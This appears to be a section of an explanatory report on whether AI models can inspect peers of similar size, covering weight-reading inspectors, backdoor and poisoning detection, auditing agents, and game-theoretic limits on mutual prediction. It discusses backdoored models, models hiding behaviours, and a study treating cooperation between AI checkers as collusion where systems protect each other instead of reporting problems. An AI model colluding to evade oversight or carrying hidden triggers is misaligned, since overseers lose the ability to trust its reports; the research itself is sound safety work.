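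These inspectors can study a model's activations only on inputs that someone has already run. An oracle might detect something strange in the activations on a trigger phrase, but if nobody knows the phrase, the oracle may have no such activations to examine. An inspector that reads the weights doesn't need a suitable input.

### Reading weights without running the network

Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The inspector was about 1.5 million times larger than its target. Qwen received each row of weights as one token, tagged with the matrix it came from.

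Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach the inspector to run the target, which is the least demanding grade of understanding. When it had to compute a whole feed-forward step in one pass, its accuracy stopped at 45%. A program that ignored that step's weights would have scored 45.1%, so the inspector had apparently learned to ignore them. They then had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and left the nonlinear functions to ordinary code. With five passes of the inspector for every pass of the target, accuracy on new networks reached 99%. The larger inspector had more than enough storage, but it needed help carrying out the steps in order.

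Kabra and colleagues next trained an inspector to answer simple questions about the weights, such as whether a network has neurons that never switch on. The training networks had various harmless defects but no backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a network's answer. They then used the inspector's answers to rank 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, by how suspicious they looked. In a randomly chosen pair of one clean and one backdoored network, the backdoored one ranked higher 93% of the time for the kind of backdoor closest to the training defects, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% when they mixed in three other kinds, some designed to escape detection.

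At one setting, the inspector caught 94% of the networks with the easiest kind of backdoor but also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 of the flagged networks would have one. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the inspector detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism.

An inspector that started from the version trained to run networks was worse at judging whether something was wrong with a network, scoring 73% on the mixture instead of 81%. Knowing how to run a network helped little with this task and sometimes hurt.

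The method doesn't yet extend to language models. If each list of 4,096 weights in the reference model became one token, the whole model would take about two million tokens, which is 15 times the longest text it can process. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to become impractical beyond a few million parameters unless someone finds a way to compress the weights.

### Capable models and raw numbers

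General-purpose language models can now read small networks without special training. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, given a small network's weights as text, could name the game the network had learned to play. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same networks and a range of inspectors. As a control, they shuffled the weights within each matrix, which destroys what the network has learned but keeps its dimensions and the set of values in each matrix.

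This makes it possible to compare inspectors of very different sizes. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, gives the sizes of several other models.

| Inspector | Parameters | Correct | Correct on shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | unpublished | 12 of 12 games | at chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | unpublished | 12 of 12 games | at chance |
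| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 6 of 12 games | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | 11 of 28 games and shapes | 4 of 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 50 of 132 games | 17 of 116 |

DeepSeek's total includes some networks that draw shapes, so its result isn't strictly comparable. Still, a model with 27 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1.7 trillion. Willison also reports that the two were only a point apart on a general index of ability, which suggests that ability predicted the results better than size did. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a newer version of Kimi-K3, got 11 of 12 games right. Anthropic's models improved similarly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right.

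Naming a network's task is a limited achievement, however. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network's dimensions can reveal its task. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The shuffled controls rule out this explanation for the games, but Goworek and colleagues found that most of the information came from the first layer, which records where objects appear on the board. A person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap. When the team trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked, including what each action did.

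### A network that inspectors could translate completely

Astra and other recent models can also write the weights of small networks. One network that Astra wrote plays a version of the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 neurons in its first layer.

Goworek and colleagues gave this network separately to Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The two could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network or simulate the game. Within about six minutes, both had written programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also described the same mechanism. The network ignores the bricks. Two neurons detect which way the ball is travelling, four others compute where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there.

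A test on 49,189 states doesn't prove the translation correct for every input, but the translation is far more than anyone has achieved with ARC's network of 432 weights, even though Astra's is about 47 times larger. The difference is that Astra designed its network as a set of rules and then converted them into weights, whereas training produced ARC's. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that couldn't write a strong Breakout network, also translated Astra's correctly. An inspector can therefore work out how a network behaves despite being less skilled than whatever produced it, at least if the network's structure is simple enough.

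### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model over many steps, choosing its own tests and tools. In July 2025, Anthropic tested agents built from its Claude models on a Claude model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent identified the flaw in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. The improvement came from using more computing time and pooling results, not from a larger auditor.

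AuditBench, released in 2026, is a broader test made up of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked. An agent investigating these models did best with tools that sent the target model many varied prompts. Tools for examining the target's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own didn't make the agent more successful. More information about the target was of little use when the agent couldn't interpret it.

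Goworek and colleagues tried auditing small language models from their weights alone. Astra read the weights as text and couldn't run any code. In 10 of 10 runs it identified a model poisoned during its original training, and in 7 of 10 runs it identified one poisoned by later training. It also identified 23 of 32 malicious adapters, which are small sets of weights that users add to a model. Open models generally did worse, though Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on the easiest of these tasks.

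However, Astra never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model would do when triggered. An inspector could still use Astra's warnings to choose which models to examine more closely, but would then have to search for the trigger by other means.

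## Two networks of similar size modelling each other

The networks that Astra and the auditing agents examined couldn't examine their inspectors. When two peers inspect each other, each may change its behaviour according to what it expects the other to do. Logicians, philosophers and game theorists have proved limits on this kind of prediction, and several hold regardless of the inspector's size.

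### A program that contradicts its predictor

Suppose someone offers a program called `predict`, which reads any other program and reports whether that program will output 0 or 1. One line of Python refutes it:

`def contrary(): return 1 - predict(contrary)`

The program `contrary` calls `predict` on itself, then outputs 0 if `predict` reports 1 and 1 if `predict` reports 0. If `predict` tries to find the answer by running `contrary`, that run calls `predict` again, and neither ever finishes. This is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof about the halting problem.

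The argument depends on computing time. Suppose `predict` always finishes within a million steps. Then `contrary` finishes within a million steps plus the few it needs for the call and the subtraction. A second predictor allowed two million steps could run `contrary` to the end and report its output correctly. But anyone can write a new version of `contrary` that calls the second predictor and takes slightly more than two million steps. So any predictor with a time limit will be wrong about some program that runs slightly longer than that limit.

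The target must also be able to consult its predictor. The reference model can't do this within one pass, because a pass takes a fixed 16 billion FLOPs per token and running a peer would use all of them. It could with a tool that runs the predictor. A short prompt telling it to get the tool's prediction of its answer and then answer differently would make it a version of `contrary`.

### Scriven's argument and its hidden premise

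The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He started from forecasts that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the US presidency. Publishing a forecast can change what people do. A forecaster could avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but Scriven pointed out that someone who knows everything the forecaster knows can work out the forecast without being told.

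In his proof, a chooser has to pick one of several options and wants above all to make the predictor wrong. The chooser knows the predictor's data and can work out what they imply before having to choose. Suppose the data imply that the chooser will pick option 3. The chooser works this out and picks something else. The data therefore imply either a false forecast or none.

This strategy is better than choosing at random, which would let the predictor be right once in every n attempts on average if there are n options. The predictor can't succeed by changing its forecast, because the chooser duplicates the predictor's final forecast. An observer might predict that the chooser won't pick option 3, but that gives very little information if there are a hundred options. Scriven also noted that a chooser with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors at once, since n different forecasts would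 cover every option.

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument needs both sides to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. If the chooser runs out of time, it never learns the forecast and can't contradict it. Scriven had tacitly assumed that some pair of time limits lets both finish, an assumption Lewis and Richardson called the Compatibility Premise.

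A simple example shows why the premise is doubtful. Suppose the predictor has to follow everything the chooser calculates and then needs another hour to reach a conclusion, and the chooser likewise needs an hour more than the predictor. If the chooser has ten hours, the predictor needs eleven, but then the chooser needs twelve, and no pair of times meets both requirements.

Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no deadline, who waits until the forecast is ready. If the predictor has no deadline either, then both finish, which again requires the premise, or neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

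They accepted that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict, as `contrary` shows. Scriven wanted a single chooser that no predictor could predict, but the argument doesn't provide one. His comparison to Gödel's theorem, in which strengthening a system of axioms always leaves some new statement unprovable, fits the weaker claim better.

The same reasoning applies to machines. The encyclopedia article *self prediction* points out that it is easy to imagine a simple machine without free will that nobody could predict under these conditions. If two networks each try to duplicate the other's forecast, at least one will fail to finish. An inspector therefore needs more computing time than a target of this kind, but it may have fewer weights and less storage.

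A predictor can rely on secrecy instead of extra time. Scriven's proof requires the chooser to know the predictor's data, and he allowed that a predictor can succeed if it has information the chooser doesn't know about. A network that can read its peer's weights while keeping its own weights and notes private has this advantage.

### Simulation that stops at random

Two peers may also want to be predicted. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Each player does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, so both take it and get $1 each, although both could have had $3 by giving. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other's program and makes the choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues count a model's weights among such programs, along with company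 bylaws and national constitutions, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares its own text with the other program's. If they are identical, it gives the $3, and otherwise it takes the $1. If both players submit it, neither gains by switching. It requires no understanding of the other program, but a single extra space in either text prevents cooperation. Two copies of a language model would pass the test, but not if one had received an extra step of training.

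A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice. If both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that the loop disappears if the players move in turn. The first player commits to copying the second, so the second has a reason to cooperate and doesn't need to simulate anything.

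Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gives a solution for players who move at the same time. With a small probability, each player's program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that cooperates outright, and every run above it copies that choice.

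If each level has a 10% chance of stopping, the first run always happens, the second happens with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on. The average is 1/0.1 = 10 runs, or nine simulations after the original run. About one game in 200 needs more than 50 runs. An opponent that always takes the dollar also gets the $3 in 10% of games, so it earns $1.30 on average, compared with $3 for a cooperator. A stopping probability of 1% would cut that opponent's average to $1.03 but raise the average number of runs to 100.

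For two copies of the reference model, mutual simulation at 10% takes about ten times as much computation as a single run. The levels alternate between the same two programs, so it doesn't need ten sets of weights. Each unfinished run may have to keep its cache of keys and values, which takes about 131 MB for a text of 1,000 tokens, so ten levels would take about 1.3 GB. Mutual simulation therefore needs more computing time and some extra working memory, but never a model larger than its target.

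With three players, each simulated program has to simulate two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that each run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, where ε is the probability that a run stops without simulating the others. When ε is 10%, that average is 1.8, so the number of runs tends to multiply, and the process has only a one in nine chance of ever ending. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulation goes. Each program passes a shortened version of the sequence to the programs it runs, so every level is closer to the end than the one above.

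Running another program to copy its choice requires only the least demanding grade of understanding. It reveals only what that program does, so it can't distinguish a partner whose cooperation depends on being copied from one that would cooperate anyway. Oesterheld's program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it a dollar more.

### Proofs about the other program

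A program can also avoid the loop by looking for a proof about its opponent. One version searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and cooperates if it finds one. The proof is trivial when the opponent is an exact copy, because both halves of the sentence describe the same program. Differences in spacing or layout hardly matter, because it is easy to prove that they don't affect what the program does.

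Another version cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a proof of P exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. A proof system can derive this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both copies find it.

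Andrew Critch later showed that this still works for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits. Duclaux and colleagues have since written out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Finding the proof makes its conclusion true. If both copies searched instead for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding it, the same reasoning would lead both to defect. Filan compares the effect to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Unlike Scriven's chooser, which makes every forecast false, these programs make one particular forecast true. Peers that aim to be predictable can therefore avoid a regress that would otherwise stop them from predicting each other.

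*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based programs also cooperate with programs that stop at random. A program that stops at random either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so the opponent can prove "if I cooperate, it will cooperate" and therefore cooperates.

All this is much harder if the opponent is a trained network. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving things about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, though one can always run the network. The resources needed for verification and the failures with ARC's small networks support that warning. Even ordinary programs have been hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

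### Predicting a probability

A predictor could also report a probability instead of a definite answer. In 2015, researchers described an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that does this for programs that can consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

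Suppose a version of `contrary` asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the case in which the oracle may answer at random. The oracle has then correctly predicted a program designed to contradict it, though the prediction is no better than a coin toss.

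Nobody can build such an oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can approximate one. Its guesses eventually get arbitrarily close, but nobody can tell at any particular moment how close they are.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Peers that can't read each other's programs have to learn from each other's moves. In a long repeated game, a player can list the strategies its opponent might be using, give each a probability and update the probabilities after every move. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such a player learns to predict its opponent if its initial beliefs give some probability to what the opponent actually does, a condition they called a grain of truth.

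The condition is hard for both players to meet at once. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player believes that the other repeats some unknown fixed pattern, the best response is to watch the opponent and adapt. That isn't a fixed pattern, so both players are wrong about each other. If they also consider adaptive strategies possible, the best response changes, and it may again be a strategy they left out.

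John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this conflict affects a wide class of repeated games, and he extended the result in 2005. Roughly, if players' beliefs let them learn to predict a sufficiently varied set of strategies, their own best strategies lie outside that set. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, from the moves they observe. A player that acts on a prediction reveals something by its move, and the opponent's reaction may make the next prediction wrong.

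In 2008, the physicist David Wolpert published a more general result about any two devices that answer questions about the world. Suppose someone asks the first device, "Will the second device answer yes?" and asks the second, "Will the first device answer no?" If the first answers yes, it is right only if the second also answers yes, which makes the second wrong. If the first answers no, it is right only if the second also answers no, which again makes the second wrong. So if anyone can ask both devices these questions at once, the two can't both be reliable about each other.

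Wolpert's result is that the two devices can't both be right, however large either one is, so it can't support the claim that a larger inspector would succeed. One device could still be right every time, and the result applies only to questions about the two devices' answers.

Reflective oracles provide a way to avoid Nachbar's conflict. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer can carry out, along with the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that whole set. If such players know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by switching strategy alone. Players who don't know the rules can also get there if they repeatedly pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true.

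An earlier version of this work, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), emphasised that the result holds even if the environment contains other such agents "of equal power". Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier version hadn't fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. Contrary to what Hayek's argument would suggest, peers can thus hold consistent and accurate beliefs about each other without either being larger. However, they can do so only with a device that no real computer can match.

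### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can make reasonable guesses about what a program will do without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 Python programs that people had written for repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to read each program and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the program to find the correct answer.

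| Model | Parameters | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 32 billion | 68.5% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 59.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% |

The best result was 88%, from OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. Larger models tended to do better, but extra computing time mattered more. The 7-billion-parameter model with step-by-step reasoning beat the 72-billion-parameter one that answered immediately, 75.1% to 59.8%. These scores still reflect many errors, and a model that always gave the more common answer would be right more than half the time. Running one of these programs for ten rounds takes a fraction of a second and is far more reliable than a model's answer.

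Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. After each match, the agents could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that, but only about 10% of the later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous one. The agents apparently found it easier to study a finished program between matches than to write one that could analyse an unknown opponent during play.

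Glass replaced programs with short prose strategies, and had a language model read both players' strategies and decide whether the first player would share a sum of money or keep it all. One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, the text is consistent with both players sharing and with both keeping the money, and further reasoning can't settle which is right. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. A language model can end a regress by judgment where a formal program would loop forever, but another model might choose differently given the same text.

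Mutual prediction may be unwelcome if two peers are supposed to check each other's work. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, such as an opponent's model family. In tests with a small library of programs, more information led to more cooperation. The researchers treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, in which two AI systems protect each other instead of reporting problems to the people in charge. They suggest that designers could control how much the systems know about each other.

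### Frozen weights

The regress concerns what a peer will do in response to its inspector, so it doesn't affect an inspector that reads a fixed copy of the weights. Such an inspector can compute the target's output for a given input, even if the input is a question about the inspector and the target answers it wrongly.

The regress returns only if the target can run or consult its inspector while it works. An inspector can prevent this by working on a copy that has no access to outside tools. The target's random choice of tokens matters little, because the inspector can calculate the probability of each token, or fix the random seed and get the same text every time. Kovarik (2024) observes that it is generally easy to run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory or inspect its source code. People can't do any of this to each other, so two networks are much better placed to model each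 other than Scriven's predictor and chooser.

Suppose that A and B each study a frozen copy of the other. Each can look for features, circuits and hidden triggers in its copy, and nothing the other network does will change the weights being studied. If B continues training while A studies the copy, A's findings may be out of date, but the same would be true for an inspector a thousand times larger than B.

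The peers' notes create a milder regress. To account for everything B has stored, A has to cover B's notes about A as well as B's weights. Those notes cover A's notes about B, and so on, like Hayek's picture that contains a picture of itself. Suppose notes are always a tenth as long as what they describe. A then needs 1.6 GB for B's weights, 0.16 GB for B's notes on A's weights, and a tenth as much for each further layer, which comes to less than 1.8 GB in total. If notes had to be as long as what they describe, every layer would add another 16 GB and the total would be infinite. Peers can therefore account for each other's notes if good explanations are shorter than what they describe, which depends on how compressible the networks are.

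### A budget for two peers

Suppose A and B are both the size of the reference model, each with eight billion weights that take up 16 GB, and A is used to study a frozen copy of B. Together their weights take up 32 GB, which fits in the 80 GB memory of one H100 with room for a cache. If B is closely related to A, many of the findings about shared structure apply, and A may already be able to interpret B's activations.

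A can consider much less at once. The reference model accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens, but suppose A has a context of one million. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits, so a full context holds at most 17 million bits, or about 2.1 MB. That is roughly 1/7,500 the size of B's weights. The cache for such a context would take about 131 GB, more than the chip can hold, but it would contain no more information about B than the 2.1 MB of text A computed it from.

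Kabra and colleagues feed in weights directly, with one row per token. This method would fit about half of B into the context, but they expect it to become impractical even for networks much smaller than B.

A therefore has to work in pieces. If it reads one token per weight, B's weights fill 8,000 contexts. A could write a 1,000-token note after each context, producing eight million tokens of notes. These would fill eight more contexts, which A could summarise in eight further notes that fit easily into one context. At 16 billion FLOPs per token, reading everything takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, and comparing each token with the others in such long contexts adds about 30 times as much. The total is about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs, or 1/180 of the compute used to train B. At the speed implied by Ameisen and colleagues' estimates, one H100 would need about three months.

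This plan works only if B has parts that A can summarise separately. If the relations between distant parts matter, every weight has to share a context with every other. A could cut B into 16,000 pieces of half a context each and read them in pairs, but reading all of the roughly 128 million pairs would take some 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, about 90 times as much as training. Even then, A would miss anything that depended on three or more pieces at once.

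Much of this reading is unnecessary if A can write and run code. A short program can go through all 16 GB in seconds, multiply matrices exactly and search for weights with a particular pattern, so A only has to read the results. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra worked this way when they translated the Breakout network. A is then limited by its skill in knowing what to look for.

A can also run B. This takes 16 billion FLOPs per token, the same as running A. A billion test tokens take 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, which is about nine hours on one chip and 1/45,000 of the computation used to train B. If A reads all of B's output, the computation roughly doubles. Tests on that scale are clearly feasible, so a network of similar size can easily reach the least demanding grade of understanding.

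Storing the results is harder. The activations after each of B's 32 layers take about 262 KB per token, so a billion tokens would fill 262 TB, about 16,000 times as much as B's weights. A would have to keep only a few measurements from each run and repeat the run if it needed others. The tests also cover only a tiny fraction of what B can do. A billion tokens make 100 million ten-token inputs, which give a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs on three in 100 million random inputs.

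### More time, more peers, more help

If A had as much computing time as B's training took, it could test B on 45 trillion tokens. Random testing on that scale would probably catch a behaviour that occurs on one in 1.5 trillion ten-token inputs, but it would almost certainly miss a hidden 100-bit trigger phrase. Extra time helps much more with reading B in pieces, where the work is finite and A can save its progress, and with reasoning step by step about what A finds.

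A thousand copies of A, each on its own chip, could finish the three months of reading in a little over two hours, but they would then have to combine what they learned. If every copy wrote a 1,000-token note for all the others, reading those notes would fill a million-token context, so no single copy would see more of B than before. The group would have more computing time and working memory than B, but hardly more stored bits than a single copy, because all the copies have the same weights. Pooling findings helped Anthropic's auditing agents, but they had only one flaw to find.

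B could explain itself to A. B's developers may also have a record of its training, which Wu and colleagues suspect an inspector will need. Checking a proof can take far less work than finding it, so A could confirm a claim it could not have discovered itself. For example, B or its developers might report that two neurons together track the largest number so far, and A could test this on a million inputs within minutes.

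A true explanation can still leave out the important part. B's side could correctly describe a thousand circuits but omit the one that responds to a trigger phrase, and testing those descriptions wouldn't reveal the omission. A would need a claim that covers every input, such as a proof that B never outputs a certain password, but nobody knows how to produce such proofs for networks of this size.

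Suppose, finally, that A is larger than B, with 70 billion parameters to B's eight billion. Running B takes the same number of FLOPs as before, though that is now about a ninth of what running A takes. A's context of a million tokens still holds only 2.1 MB. A may be more skilled, but Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter explainer described the reference model's features no better than the reference model did. A's larger size doesn't reduce the number of possible trigger phrases either.

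B can inspect A too. It can read A's 140 GB of weights from a disk in pieces, and running A on a billion test tokens would take 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, about 1/5,000 of the compute used to train B. If the two are instead trying to outguess each other, as in Scriven's argument, the result depends on which finishes first. The larger network isn't guaranteed to win with equal compute, because it uses nearly nine times as many FLOPs per token of reasoning.
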